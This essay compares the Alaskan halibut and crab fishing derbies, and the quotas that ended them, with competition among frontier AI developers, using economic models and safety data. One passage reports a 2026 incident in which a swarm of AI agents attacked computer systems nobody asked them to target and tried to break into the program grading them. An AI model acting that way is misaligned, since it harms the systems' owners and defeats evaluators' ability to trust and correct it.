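# What the end of fishing derbies can teach about slowing the race between AI developers

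## Fishing derbies and the race between AI developers

A fishing derby, or race to fish, is a fishery in which boats compete to catch as much as they can before the fleet reaches a shared limit and the season closes. The halibut fishery off Alaska became one in the 1980s. Halibut are large flatfish that crews catch on longlines, which carry many baited hooks. The season fell from about 125 days in 1975 to about 25 days in 1980, according to Kotlarov (2018) in *Development and Evolution of the Alaska Halibut and Sablefish Fisheries*. By the late 1980s it lasted two or three days, with thousands of boats on the water. In 1995 the US government ended the derby by giving each participant a quota.

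The season shrank because the fleet grew faster than the catch, not because fish were scarce. Commercial landings rose from 22 million pounds in 1977 to 74 million in 1988, while the season collapsed. Almost any vessel would do, including an open skiff, and a newcomer needed little more than some longline gear. Salmon boats joined when salmon fishing was poor, and larger crab boats came over after the Bering Sea crab stocks failed. Managers limited the year's catch but let in anyone with a licence, so they shortened the season to stay within the limit. Something similar had happened in the 1950s, when the season fell to 52 days in the Gulf of Alaska and to 21 in southeastern Alaska and British Columbia. By 1962, economists were warning of an unmanageably short race.

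A reporter for the Los Angeles Times, in *A Catch as Catch Can Fish Plan* (1992), described that year's spring opening. About 4,000 boats and 10,000 people fished for 24 hours without sleep and landed some 27 million pounds, 60% of the Gulf's limit for the year. The weather was kind. The year before it had not been, and one Coast Guard officer recalled logging 13 distress calls in a single hour. Many fellow fishermen ignored them, since stopping to help could cost a crew its year's wages. Clem Tillion, who oversaw fisheries policy for the state, called the system "murder" in the Alaska Department of Fish and Game's *Rethinking Fisheries*, because a small boat that stayed in port on a bad day lost its whole season. (How many of the deaths at sea the derby itself caused is harder to establish than such accounts suggest.)

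The derby also wasted fish. Crews set more line than they could haul back before the closing hour, and the abandoned hooks kept killing fish. The North Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Twenty-Year Review of the Pacific Halibut and Sablefish Individual Fishing Quota* (2016) puts the loss at between 0.77 and 3.27 million pounds of halibut a year in the decade before quotas. In the last three derby years it averaged a little over a million pounds, perhaps two or three per cent of the Alaskan catch. The damage to the fish that reached port was probably the larger commercial cost. Processors received most of a year's supply in a few days and had to freeze it; less than 20% went to market fresh in 1992–94. The director of the US–Canadian halibut commission told the Los Angeles Times of a boat that brought in 70,000 pounds, 15,000 of them already spoiled. Alaskan crews were getting a third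 to a half of the price that Canadians got for fresh halibut.

The short season is good evidence of haste, but much weaker evidence of how many boats Alaska had to spare. Fishermen and regulators told the newspaper that 100 or 200 good boats could have taken the whole Gulf catch, which makes the other few thousand look like surplus. Hartley and Fina, in *Changes in Fleet Capacity Following the Introduction of Individual Vessel Quotas*, object that halibut was a sideline. An average of 3,275 vessel-owners landed it each year between 1984 and 1990, and it brought them less than a quarter of their fishing revenue. Most of the boats had other work for the rest of the year.

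### What replaced the derby

The Council, a regional body that recommends fishing rules to the federal government, began in 1983 by proposing a three-year halt to new entrants. The Secretary of Commerce rejected it, partly because the White House budget office argued that a halt alone would not end the race, since the boats already in the fishery would keep competing. The Council also considered limits on licences and gear. These are all input controls, meaning limits on what participants use to compete (boats, gear, days at sea) rather than on what they obtain. The ever shorter season was also an input control, and crews had responded by fishing harder.

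While the Council deliberated, the race got worse. People expected any new system to involve grandfathering, which means giving out free rights in proportion to past activity, so they entered the fishery to build up a record. Kotlarov reports that some boats fished for halibut at a loss to build one. The Council finally voted seven to four for individual quotas in 1991.

The arrangement has two layers. Each year a public authority sets the total allowable catch, the most fish that the whole fleet may land. (For halibut the authority is the treaty commission of the United States and Canada.) Each participant holds a lasting percentage share, and multiplying that share by the year's total gives the holder's individual fishing quota, the right to land a set amount in that year:

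individual fishing quota = (holder's share units ÷ all share units) × total allowable catch

Suppose the total allowed catch is 40 million pounds. A holder with 0.1% of the share units may land 40,000 pounds. If scientists find fewer fish the next year and the commission cuts the total to 30 million, the holder may land 30,000. The holder's limit doesn't depend on who leaves harbour first in either year. The actual rules apply the formula separately to each stretch of coast, and holders may buy and sell shares within limits.

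Catch shares are systems that divide the total allowable catch among individuals or groups in advance. NOAA Fisheries describes Alaska's halibut and sablefish programme as the largest in the United States (*Pacific Halibut and Sablefish Individual Fishing Quota (IFQ) Program in Alaska*). Quota holders can now fish at any time in a season of more than eight months.

### The AI developers

The other half of the comparison is the companies that build AI models, computer programs that learn from very large amounts of data to write, reason, produce software and carry out tasks. A frontier developer is a company or state body that builds models at or near the highest capability yet reached. In late 2026 the leaders are the American companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with Meta and Elon Musk's AI company also competing for the lead. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI are some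 months behind. All of them depend on compute, the computing work used to train or run a model, which engineers count in arithmetic operations.

AI developers compete for customers and investors. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic alone entered compute agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, many of them stretching years ahead. A company with such commitments needs revenue soon, and to get it, the company needs a model that buyers prefer to its rivals'. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. If so, the developer with the best model also has the best tool for building the next one, an advantage that has no counterpart in fishing.

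Haste might reduce safety work because developing a model quickly and making it safe require the same staff, compute and time. Before a developer relies on a model, it can test whether the model pursues the goals its makers intended, whether it deceives or cheats, and whether criminals could use it for cyberattacks or to make biological weapons. During each month of testing, a rival may release something better. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model this trade-off formally in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. In their model, having more firms shifts resources from safety towards speed.

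Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that commercial incentives can drive a "race to the bottom". He cites an incident earlier in 2026, involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to break into the program that graded them. The economic damage was minimal, but Amodei worries that a more capable swarm that behaves no better could arrive within 6 to 12 months. He thinks an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the danger. Amodei has a stake in the matter, since a slowdown on the terms he proposes would leave Anthropic's commercial position intact, but his account deserves some weight because he is also describing pressures on his own company.

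### Whether it is a race

American officials of both parties call AI development a race, usually with China. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, collect examples of this language to criticise it. The White House opened its AI Action Plan by declaring a race for "global dominance". Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of Defense, has said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, has warned that a country that falls behind on AI will fall behind everywhere.

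The better argument for the word, set out in *Who Can Say No?*, is based on what each company can control rather than on officials' use of the term. Each company can slow its own work but not the others'. A company that pauses alone could lose years of work and its place at the frontier without making the world any safer, because the rest would carry on. A halibut captain facing a bad forecast in 1991 was in much the same position.

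Arbel and Tokson, who are law professors, think the word "race" describes AI development inaccurately and leads to harmful policy. They see no finish line in AI, because a country's lead is only temporary unless it conquers or disables its rival. Moving faster doesn't reliably create a lead either, because knowledge spreads to competitors. OpenAI released o1, its first model built to reason at length before answering, in September 2024 and disclosed little about its methods. But competitors could see from the release that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later. Anthropic has documented campaigns in which Chinese developers used roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to extract training material from its models. Being first may not lock in customers either, since many switch between models based on cost and convenience.

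They concede that some technological leads have lasted for decades, as with stealth aircraft and the most advanced chip-making machines, but attribute this to factories and tacit skill that are much harder to copy than an algorithm. They also consider whether self-improving AI would turn a small lead into a permanent one, but answer that diminishing returns are normal and that electricity and hardware would become the bottleneck. This answer is the weakest part of their case. The paper appeared in May 2026, before the acceleration that Amodei describes, and if a few months' lead does compound, much of the rest of the argument matters less.

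Katja Grace raises a different objection in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, on her blog worldspiritsockpuppet. She grants that the developers are behaving like racers but questions whether going fast serves even their selfish interests, since people can play chess intensely in a place where all the prizes are for checkers. Arbel and Tokson add that belief in a race may produce its own evidence, because each side sees the other's hurry as a reason to hurry.

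This affects the comparison with fishing less than one might expect. The halibut derby had no winner, and nobody gained a lasting advantage from it. Crews hurried because an extra hour of fishing earned them more money, and because other boats would catch the fish they left behind. The comparison therefore needs only the claim that a developer gains by being quicker than its rivals, even if the gain is temporary. Arbel and Tokson's own examples give that claim some support. Google published the design behind today's language models in 2017, and OpenAI, then a small laboratory, overtook Google by moving fastest to use it. Their argument is mainly against an all-out national sprint. It leaves the pressure on individual companies largely unchanged, and they themselves say that a race posture gives laboratories either a real reason or a convenient excuse for neglecting safety.

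A more serious difficulty is that the supply of halibut is finite within a season, and it is not obvious that AI developers are using up anything in the same way. No authority announces an annual limit on AI development, and developers don't all have to stop work at a set time.

### The question and the literature

Quotas removed the reward for fishing quickly without forbidding it. The question for AI is which part of the fisheries remedy, if any, would remove the reward for racing: the total limit, the individual shares, the trading, the safety inspections, the monitoring, or the boundary that keeps outsiders off the grounds. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) gives some theoretical reason to look at the reward before the speed. In its calibrated model, removing the contest for a commercial prize closes over ninety per cent of the gap in catastrophe risk between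 racing and coordinated laboratories, although the figure depends on assumptions about the prize and the racing speed. The question also has some practical urgency, because *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) recounts that the heads of several leading American developers backed Amodei's call in September 2026 to slow down.

Little has been written that directly compares fishing derbies with the race between AI developers. In *Why AGI is not like climate change*, the writer act65 uses overfishing as an example of a game in which cooperation can become the best choice over time, but addresses how to save the fish, not how to stop the boats from racing. Other work considers tradable rights but draws on emissions trading. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) proposes a market in tradable rights to make AI computing more efficient. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026)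 discusses "Plan A", in which countries would cap their total production of robots and compute and sell permits to the highest bidder. Applying lessons from the halibut fishery to AI therefore requires inferring most of the steps from work on fishing and work on AI, which rarely refer to each other. Even the closest proposals ration something different from what a fishing quota rations. A compute permit, a tradable right to use a stated amount of compute under a cap, limits the resources developers use to compete, as a rule about boats or hooks would, but leaves the prize open to whoever gets there first.

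## How a catch limit made boats race and individual quotas slowed them

A total allowable catch limits how much fish the whole fleet can land, but not which boats catch it. In *Slowing the race to fish*, Birkenbach, Kaczan and Smith observe that such a cap can leave fish for the future but does nothing about the incentive to race, and can even make the racing worse. The same rule can therefore protect the stock and still produce a two-day season.

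### Why the season kept shrinking

Suppose that each boat catches a fixed fraction q of the fish present each day. A fleet of E boats then catches the fraction qE per day, and a stock that begins the season at X shrinks to X·exp(−qET) after T days. Managers close the season when the fleet has caught the limit Q, which leaves X − Q in the sea. Setting these two expressions for the remaining stock equal and solving for T gives the length of the season:

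T = ln(X/(X − Q)) / (qE)

If the stock is 100 units and the limit is 20, the numerator is ln(100/80), or 0.223. If q is 0.0001, one boat takes a ten-thousandth of the stock in a day. A fleet of 100 boats then takes 1% of the fish each day and fills the limit in 22.3 days, while a fleet of 1,000 boats fills it in 2.2 days. Both fleets leave 80 units of fish.

The length of the season depends on more than the number of boats, because q depends on what the crews do. A crew that sets twice as many hooks or fishes through the night shortens the season, just as a second boat would. Cutting the number of fishing days therefore worked badly as an input control, because each cut gave crews a reason to add gear or sleep less, and managers then had to cut again.

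If 4,000 boats landed 27 million pounds in the 24-hour halibut opening of 1992, the average boat landed about 6,750 pounds. At that rate, 200 boats would have needed about 33 days to take the Gulf's whole limit of some 45 million pounds. No crew could fish around the clock for a month, but many of the 4,000 boats were skiffs, which lowered the average. The fishermen who thought 100 or 200 good boats could do the job therefore had a plausible case.

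A very short season also makes the limit harder to hit. In the example above, closing six hours late would put the 100-boat fleet about 1% over the limit and the 1,000-boat fleet about 10% over. Alaska's managers came closer to their limit than the 1,000-boat fleet would. According to the North Pacific Fishery Management Council, halibut landings averaged 48.2 million pounds a year in 1992–94, about 2% over the average limit of 47.1 million.

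In *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource*, Gordon (1954) gave the classic explanation for why the boats kept coming. He argued that most of what people call overfishing or depletion reflects the fact that the sea's resources "yield no economic rent". Rent here means the income left after paying for boats, fuel and labour and giving the owner a normal return on their money. While a fishery earns rent, it attracts more boats, and nobody can keep them out because nobody owns the fish. More and more crews share the same fish until the rent is gone.

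Gordon's theory needs some adjustment for halibut, because the authorities limited the catch. Homans and Wilen (1997) make that adjustment in *A Model of Regulated Open Access Resource Use*. In their model, regulators choose a target catch that keeps the stock safe, then set the length of the season according to the fleet's fishing capacity. Given that season, boats enter until the rent is gone. Homans and Wilen solve for the catch, fleet capacity, season length and stock size together, and they apply the model using estimates from the North Pacific halibut fishery. The catch limit can keep the stock healthy while the fleet earns nothing beyond its costs, because the waste Gordon described shifts to surplus boats, gear and haste.

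Under this theory, growing demand for fresh fish shortens the season and leads to a market for processed fish, as Homans and Wilen (2000) show in *Market Rent Dissipation in Regulated Open Access Fisheries*. Higher prices draw in more fishing power, so the catch arrives in a shorter burst and processors can't sell it all fresh. Demand for fresh halibut therefore helped create a fishery that froze most of its catch.

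### Why each boat hurried

The season formula takes the power of each boat as given. To see why crews chose so much of it, treat the season as a contest. Let e_i be the effort of boat i, which includes its hooks, its engine, its crew and the hours they go without sleep, and let c be the cost of one unit of effort. The price of fish is p. Since the limit fixes the fleet's total catch at Q, it also fixes the fleet's total revenue at pQ, and each boat's portion depends on its effort compared with everybody else's:

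profit of boat i = pQ·e_i/Σe − c·e_i

Write S for the fleet's total effort, Σe. One more unit of effort brings boat i additional revenue of pQ(S − e_i)/S² and costs c, so the crew adds effort until the two are equal. If all n boats are alike, S equals n·e, and the condition becomes pQ(n − 1)/(n²e) = c. Each boat therefore spends c·e = pQ(n − 1)/n². Multiplying by n gives the spending of the whole fleet:

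total spending on effort = pQ·(n − 1)/n

Two boats spend half the value of the catch on competing for it. Ten boats spend 90%, and a hundred spend 99%.

Suppose the catch is worth $100 million and there are 100 boats. Each sells $1 million of fish, spends $990,000 on effort and keeps $10,000. If every boat halved its effort, each would still sell $1 million of fish but would keep $505,000. If only one boat halved its effort, its sales would drop to about $502,500 and its profit to about $7,500. If the other 99 had all slowed down, a boat that stayed at full effort would make a profit of about $990,000, nearly twice what it would make by joining them. Every owner would therefore be far better off in a slower fishery, but none can bring that about by slowing down alone.

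I trust the direction of this result much more than the 99% figure. The model treats total revenue as fixed however little anyone fishes, but in reality some of the effort is needed to catch the fish. Real boats also differ, and a skipper with lower costs than the rest keeps more of the revenue. If the cost of effort rises with its square, perhaps because the twentieth hour awake is much harder than the tenth, the fleet spends only half as large a share, (n − 1)/2n.

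<br>

When crews can add as much fishing power as they like at a constant cost, the number of boats affects the fleet's total effort less than the value of the catch and the cost of that power do. The total effort of a fleet of n boats is (pQ/c)·(n − 1)/n, so with ten boats it is 90% of what it would be with an unlimited number. Cutting a fleet from a thousand boats to ten, and changing nothing else, would therefore reduce total effort by only about 10%. This supports the White House budget office's 1983 objection that a halt to new entrants would leave the existing boats competing.

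Birkenbach, Kaczan and Smith credit the alternative to Francis Christy, an economist at the research institute Resources for the Future, who suggested it more than forty years before they wrote in 2017. Christy's idea was to set a limit for the fishery and divide it among individuals. If boat i holds a fixed share s_i, its profit becomes

profit of boat i = p·s_i·Q − c·e_i

Effort no longer appears in the revenue term. Once the crew has done enough fishing to land its quota, any further effort is pure cost. In the example, a boat with a 1% share that halves its effort still sells $1 million of fish, provided it can land them in the longer time, and keeps $505,000 whatever the other 99 do. The crew can look for the cheapest way to catch its fish and the best time to sell them. (Whether AI developers compete for anything that an authority could divide in this way is a much harder question.)

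Fishing early still has some advantage under a quota, because the quota guarantees its holder a weight of fish but not the cost of catching them. In the season example the stock falls from 100 to 80, so a crew fishing on the last day needs 25% more effort for the same catch than a crew fishing on the first. That penalty is mild compared with a derby, in which a crew that arrives late finds the season closed. In *Markov-Perfect Rent Dissipation in Rights-Based Fisheries*, Valcu-Lisman and Weninger (2013) attribute losses that can persist under tradable quotas to fish of unequal value, crowding on the fishing grounds, competition over revenue, and uncertainty about the stock. They conclude, however, that a standard quota programme dissipates its rents only under fairly special conditions.

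### Halibut and sablefish after 1995

Under individual quotas, fishing in Alaska took place on far more days of the season. The North Pacific Fishery Management Council uses an index that divides the number of days on which fishing occurred by the maximum possible. For halibut the index averaged 0.01 in 1992–94, or two or three days in an eight-month season. The Council puts it at between 0.68 and 0.75 under quotas, although its own annual figures go as high as 0.81, in 1996. For sablefish, a deep-water species in the same programme, the index rose from 0.07 to between 0.93 and 0.98.

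Part of this increase follows almost by definition, because managers no longer had to close the fishery to keep the fleet within the limit and so left it open for most of the year. It is more informative that crews used the extra time. But the index counts a day as fished if anyone was fishing, a condition easily met in a fishery with many boats. It can't show whether a particular crew worked at a humane pace at sea.

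Plentiful fish do not explain the long season. The halibut limit fell from 59 million pounds in 2003 to 16 million in 2014, but the index fell only from 0.72 to 0.68. The sablefish limit roughly halved between 1995 and 2015, while its index stayed above 0.9. The Council also reports that biologists have found no direct link between the quota programme and the overall abundance of either species. This is what the theory predicts, since the total limit protects the stock and dividing it into shares changes only how the fleet catches the fish.

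Landings became easier to keep within the limit. In 1995 crews landed 32.3 million of the 37.4 million pounds of halibut allowed, and in most later years they landed well over 90% of the limit. The Council thinks quota holders leave a margin to avoid exceeding their individual quotas. Some also hold quotas too small to be worth a trip. Sablefish crews leave somewhat more of their limit uncaught, probably because fishing in the remote Bering Sea and Aleutians is so expensive.

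The Council also credits the longer season with removing unused gear from the fishing grounds. Crews no longer had to finish before a closing hour, so they could go back for lines that bad weather had forced them to leave behind.

Selling fresh fish gave crews a positive reason to spread out their landings. British Columbia offers the best comparison because it adopted individual quotas for halibut in 1991, four years before Alaska. In *Do Catch Shares Increase Prices?*, Birkenbach, Kaczan and colleagues collect the earlier research on this change. The share of British Columbia's catch that wholesalers sold fresh rose from 42% to 94%, and the price paid to fishermen rose by 22% to 34%. British Columbian halibut had sold for 15% more than Alaskan halibut before the change, and it sold for 70% more afterwards, while Alaskan crews were still fishing in a derby. A general rise in demand for halibut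 would have raised both prices, so the widening gap is better evidence of the quotas' effect than the price rise alone.

### The pace of work on the crab boats

Crab is the better case for judging how hard crews worked, because the records include the number of pots they lifted. A crab pot is a steel cage that weighs 750 to 850 pounds when empty, and the crew launches and retrieves it from an open deck. Before the crab rationalization of 2005, the authorities had tried to restrain the Bering Sea fleet by limiting licences. Lincoln and Woodley report in *Review of Safety Under the Crab Rationalization Management Program* that the fleet's catching power still greatly exceeded the crab available. Between 2001 and 2005, the number of boats fishing for snow crab fell from 207 to 167, yet the season shrank from 30 days to 6.

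Lincoln and Woodley's figures for the last derby season and the first quota season in each fishery look like this:

| | Red king crab, 2004 | Red king crab, 2005–06 | Snow crab, 2005 | Snow crab, 2005–06 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boats | 251 | 89 | 167 | 78 |
| Days fished | 3 | 16.3 | 6 | 26.1 |
| Pots lifted by the fleet | 90,976 | 99,573 | 69,863 | 108,320 |
| Pots lifted per boat per day | 121 | 69 | 70 | 53 |

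In the king crab fishery, roughly a third of the boats lifted slightly more pots than the whole fleet had the year before. Each boat lifted about three times as many over the season, but had more than five times as many days to do it. Over all the seasons from 2001 to 2009–10, the number of days fished rose from 3–5 per season to 13–23, and the average number of pots each boat lifted per day fell by 32%.

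For snow crab, the reported fall in daily pot lifts is only 17%, in large part because of one unusual season. In 2001 each boat made just 28 lifts per day, against 68 to 81 in the next four seasons. Without 2001, the fall is about 28%. The 2001 figure may be partly an artefact of how days were counted. For the derby years "days fished" means the length of the season, while for the quota years it means days on which boats reported fishing. A derby boat that sat out part of a 30-day season would therefore seem to have worked more slowly than it did. This inconsistency matters much less for king crab, because few boats can have rested for long in a three-day season. If anything, it makes the slowdown look smaller than it was.

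The crews still hurried to some extent. Some told the investigators that they slept more and no longer stayed up for three or four days straight, but Lincoln and Woodley had not been able to verify this across the fleet, and they also report that crews kept pushing to catch the boat's quota as quickly as possible. Every day at sea costs money, and many of the men had built careers on their ability to work fast for long periods. In the first couple of years, processors set rigid delivery dates, and harvesters complained of a new "race" to meet them. Processors later became more flexible, especially when a captain had a safety reason for delay.

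These pressures differ from the one that quotas were meant to remove. An owner can weigh saving fuel against the crew's need for rest, and doesn't lose any crab to another boat by making a slower trip. But these pressures help explain why the daily pace fell by a third or less when the number of fishing days rose several times over.

### Thirty-nine fisheries and their controls

Halibut and king crab were extreme derbies, so advocates of quotas like to cite them. A fairer test would look at all the fisheries that switched to quotas and ask what would have happened to them otherwise. Birkenbach, Kaczan and Smith (2017), in *Catch shares slow the race to fish*, attempted this for 39 American fisheries, including Atlantic cod, Gulf of Mexico red snapper and Pacific halibut. KPBS's *The Race To Fish Slows Down* (2017) gives the combined value of the 39 fisheries as $402 million.

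They matched each fishery that adopted catch shares with a similar one that did not adopt them at the same time, and compared how the timing of the catch changed in the two. Suppose one fishery took five months to land most of its catch before the change and seven months afterwards, while its control went from five months to six. The estimated effect would be one month, since the season would probably have lengthened by a month anyway. They measured how unevenly the catch was spread over the year with a Gini coefficient, which economists usually apply to incomes. It is zero when the catch is the same every month and approaches one when nearly all of it is landed in a single month. They then estimated the average effect both by pooling all the data and by combining separate estimates for the 39 pairs.

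Birkenbach found in *New evidence that catch shares slow the "race to fish"* that boats in a catch-share fishery took, on average, about one extra month to bring in 80% of the year's catch. The halibut season changed much more, but the average includes fisheries where other rules had already lengthened the season, and some where the old season had consisted of several small derbies instead of one large one. It also leaves out the Bering Sea crab fisheries and Alaskan pollock, for which only annual data were available. The average over these 39 fisheries is therefore a reasonable guide to the effect of quotas in a typical fishery, but a poor guide to their effect in a severe derby.

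The method depends heavily on the controls. No one assigned catch shares to fisheries at random, and a control is useful only if the quota fishery would have followed the same trend without quotas. Boats could also have left the quota fishery and joined the control, which would have sped up fishing there and exaggerated the benefit of quotas. In their later work on prices, Birkenbach and colleagues argue that distance and limits on entry made such moves difficult. That seems reasonable, and the 2017 result is still much stronger evidence than the simple before-and-after comparisons mostly used to support quotas until then. Birkenbach and colleagues concede in the 2017 paper that critics had some grounds for suspecting fisheries economists of groupthink.

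Birkenbach and colleagues had originally set out to study prices, and in the same 39 fisheries they found mixed evidence that catch shares raise the price of fish. Prices tended to rise for species that sell well fresh, or where crews had some other reason to avoid flooding the market. They fell for other species, possibly because crews used their new freedom to cut costs. A crew might wait for the spawning season, when fish gather in dense groups and are cheap to catch, and accept a lower price for landing them all at once.

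### Species that sped up

In a handful of the 39 fisheries, the season became shorter after catch shares arrived, by more than chance would readily explain. The researchers had expected some fisheries to show no effect, but the shorter seasons surprised them. Most of these exceptions were fisheries for lower-priced fish that boats caught alongside something more valuable. In the clearest example, New England, Birkenbach (2018) reports in *More Value From the Same Fish* that the cod season lengthened relative to its control, while the haddock season shortened.

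Birkenbach, Cojocaru and colleagues offer an explanation in *Seasonal Harvest Patterns in Multispecies Fisheries*, starting with a boat that holds a quota for a single species. If the price drops when the fleet lands a lot of fish at once, the owner does best by spreading the catch over the year. If the price is set on a world market and local landings don't affect it, the owner does best by catching the whole quota in the first month, when fish are most plentiful and the money comes in sooner. A guaranteed share thus makes a slow season possible, but owners also have to gain from fishing slowly.

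The boat now has two quotas and a limited amount of fishing time. One species, like cod, is valuable, but its price falls when landings are heavy. The other sells for less, at a steady world price. The model first simulates the old system by having crews plan only one month ahead, as they might if they expected the season to close. They concentrate on the valuable fish and catch the cheaper one in their spare time. In month 10 the fleet reaches the catch limit for the valuable species and switches entirely to the other, and by month 11 both seasons are over.

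With individual quotas, the same crews can plan the whole year. They spread their catch of the valuable species over all twelve months to keep its price up, which frees some time in the early months. They use that time to catch the cheap species, whose price won't fall as a result, and finish that quota early. The catch of the cheap species therefore becomes more concentrated, although nobody is racing for either species.

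To see whether real crews behave like this, Birkenbach and her co-authors examined the logbooks of Norwegian trawlers from 2004 to 2006. These boats held individual quotas for cod, haddock and saithe, a relative of cod. Cod sold for an average of 13.68 kroner a kilogram, haddock for 9.21 and saithe for 5.62. The trawlers reached 80% of their annual catch of saithe first, then of haddock, and last of cod, whereas a crew that wanted its money as soon as possible would have caught the cod first. They also spread their cod catch more evenly over the year than the other two. All three species gather to spawn between February and April, which makes them cheaper to catch. In those months saithe landings rose and haddock landings fell, while cod landings did not change significantly. The crews appear to have made time for the saithe by putting off the haddock.

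The Norwegian evidence is good support for the theory of how quota holders divide their time. It is weaker as an explanation of what happened in New England, because the Norwegian boats had quotas throughout the period. The account of the transition comes from the simulation, which relies on the assumption that derby crews look only a month ahead. A change in the haddock stock that the control fishery did not share could have produced a similar pattern.

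Despite the early rush on haddock, catch shares seem to have slowed the New England fleet as a whole over the year. Birkenbach, Lee and Smith (2024) modelled which fish each boat chose to pursue, allowing for weather, costs and prices, and simulated the fishery with and without catch shares. They found that catch shares brought longer and more even seasons, fewer closures and somewhat higher revenue from groundfish, the group of bottom-dwelling species that includes cod and haddock. Boats also spread their effort more evenly among the stocks.

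An earlier haddock season is fairly harmless if every boat has its own haddock quota. The outcome is worse if the freed boats turn to a species without individual quotas, because boats still race to catch that species and the new arrivals add fishing power. Birkenbach and colleagues cite several studies that found fishing effort moving from tightly regulated species to unregulated or loosely regulated ones. Their model suggests that the problem is greatest while a fleet still has the surplus boats it built up during the race, since owners have already paid for them and want to keep them busy. Even the Norwegian trawlers took about a sixth of their catch from species outside the three quotas. Some of Norway's other species have only a fleet-wide limit, and some have no limit.

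## How much of the fall in deaths came from ending the race

Far fewer people die on Bering Sea crab boats now than in the 1990s, but quotas can't explain all of the decline. Deaths had already fallen steeply by the time quotas came in 2005 and slowed the work. That earlier drop followed the Coast Guard's move to start inspecting boats at the dock in 1999.

### The crab boats before quotas

Lincoln and Woodley count 73 deaths in the crab fisheries between August 1990 and March 1999. Fifty people died when 12 boats capsized or sank, 18 went overboard, and five died in accidents on deck. This was a rate of 770 deaths a year per 100,000 full-time workers, compared with about four for American workers in general. A crew member who fishes for a tenth of the year counts as a tenth of a full-time worker, so the rate measures danger per unit of time at sea and doesn't fall just because the season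 gets shorter.

Most of the crab fleet was obeying the federal safety law, which required survival suits, life rafts and emergency beacons. This equipment saved lives. *Occupational Fatalities in the United States Commercial Fishing Industry, 2000-2009* (Lincoln and Lucas, 2010) reports that the survival rate among people aboard vessels lost in Alaska rose from 73% in 1991 to 93% in 1998. But the number of vessels lost each year hardly changed, because the law dealt with surviving a sinking, not with preventing one.

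The crab boats sank largely because of how crews loaded them. A naval architect specifies in each boat's stability letter how many pots it can safely carry. Crews stacked the pots up to 27 feet high on deck, where freezing spray covered them in ice and made the boat top-heavy. At least eight of the 12 lost boats were carrying pots to or from the fishing grounds.

State officials already visited the boats before each season to check their tanks. In October 1999 Coast Guard officers began going with them to check the load on deck against the limit in each boat's stability letter. The officers could keep an overloaded boat in port until the captain took pots off. Over the next five years they found only one or two such boats a season in a fleet of about 250, but the fleet had been losing only one or two boats a year. The checks probably also deterred other captains from overloading, since a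 boat held in port on the opening day of a three-day season could lose much of its year's income.

The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, the federal agency that studies deaths at work, describes the result in *Commercial Fishing Safety in Alaska* as "like flipping a switch". Deaths dropped from about eight a year to less than one. The death rate fell by less, from 768 per 100,000 in 1990–1999 to 305 in 2000–2006, or by 60%. The number of deaths fell further than the rate because there was much less crab fishing, as stocks had declined and managers had closed three of the six main fisheries. The published rates imply that the fleet employed the equivalent of about 1,050 full-time workers a year in the 1990s and about 470 in the following decade. With that much less work, deaths would have fallen by about half even if fishing had remained just as dangerous.

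NIOSH and Coast Guard authors credit the checks with the 60% fall in the death rate. Their agencies devised the programme, and they may be giving the checks somewhat too much credit. They had no similar fleet without checks for comparison. The Coast Guard also stationed helicopters nearer the fishing grounds, and from 2001 the state could postpone an opening by up to 48 hours if a storm would hamper rescues. The years 2000–2006 also include the first quota seasons.

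Even so, deaths fell where one would expect the checks to have an effect. At the 1990s rate, the smaller amount of fishing in 2000–2009 would have produced about six fatal sinkings. There were two, which killed seven people. Luck could have played a part in such small numbers, but quotas cannot explain why boats became safer before 2005, when the derby was at its most frantic.

### What quotas added

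Quotas removed a reason to overload, since extra pots no longer brought a boat extra crab. Between 2007 and 2009, every boat the Coast Guard checked in Dutch Harbor, the main crab port, was within its stability instructions. They carried 77% of the pots allowed in the first year, 82% in the second and 85% in the third. No figures exist from before 2005, so it is unclear how much of this restraint was new.

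The fleet also changed. The number of king crab boats under 85 feet long fell by 93%, while the number 125 feet or longer fell by 62%, so a larger share of crews worked on large boats that could handle heavy weather. Owners who had been making little profit, and perhaps putting off repairs, sold or laid up their boats. Crews who had fished for crab a few days a year now fished for months, and knew their boats and shipmates better. They also had more chance to rest.

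Captains told Lincoln and Woodley that they now waited in port when the forecast was bad. Twelve cooperatives, which together held 70% of the quota, could also move quota between boats to get them off the grounds before a storm. Both practices should have made the work safer. But the fleet was already losing only about one person a year when quotas began, so any further improvement would be very hard to detect in the death figures.

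One part of the quota programme made fishing more dangerous. To protect jobs in remote ports, it required boats to land some of their crab in particular communities, including the Pribilof Islands in the Bering Sea. In 2007 a fire disabled one of the two floating processing plants that were due to work in the north. Deliveries fell behind, and ice temporarily trapped three crab boats outside the harbour of St. Paul, one of the islands. Lincoln and Woodley recommended an emergency exemption from the landing rules.

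### The loss of the Destination

The crab boat Destination capsized near the Pribilofs on 11 February 2017, and all six people aboard died. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Capsizing and Sinking of Fishing Vessel Destination* (2018), the boat had left Dutch Harbor two days earlier with 200 pots on deck, when heavy freezing spray was forecast. The captain had declined the Coast Guard's offer of a 15-minute stability check because it was not compulsory, and said that he had completed one in October and was now carrying fewer pots.

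The boat would probably have passed. Its stability booklet allowed 224 pots at 700 pounds each, but a pot that investigators recovered weighed 840. The boat also carried far more bait than the booklet allowed for, and steel that a shipyard had added years after a naval architect prepared the booklet. Together these came to about 45,000 pounds, as much as another 50 pots. Ice added another 92 to 154 tonnes by the time the boat capsized, according to an estimate by researchers at Memorial University.

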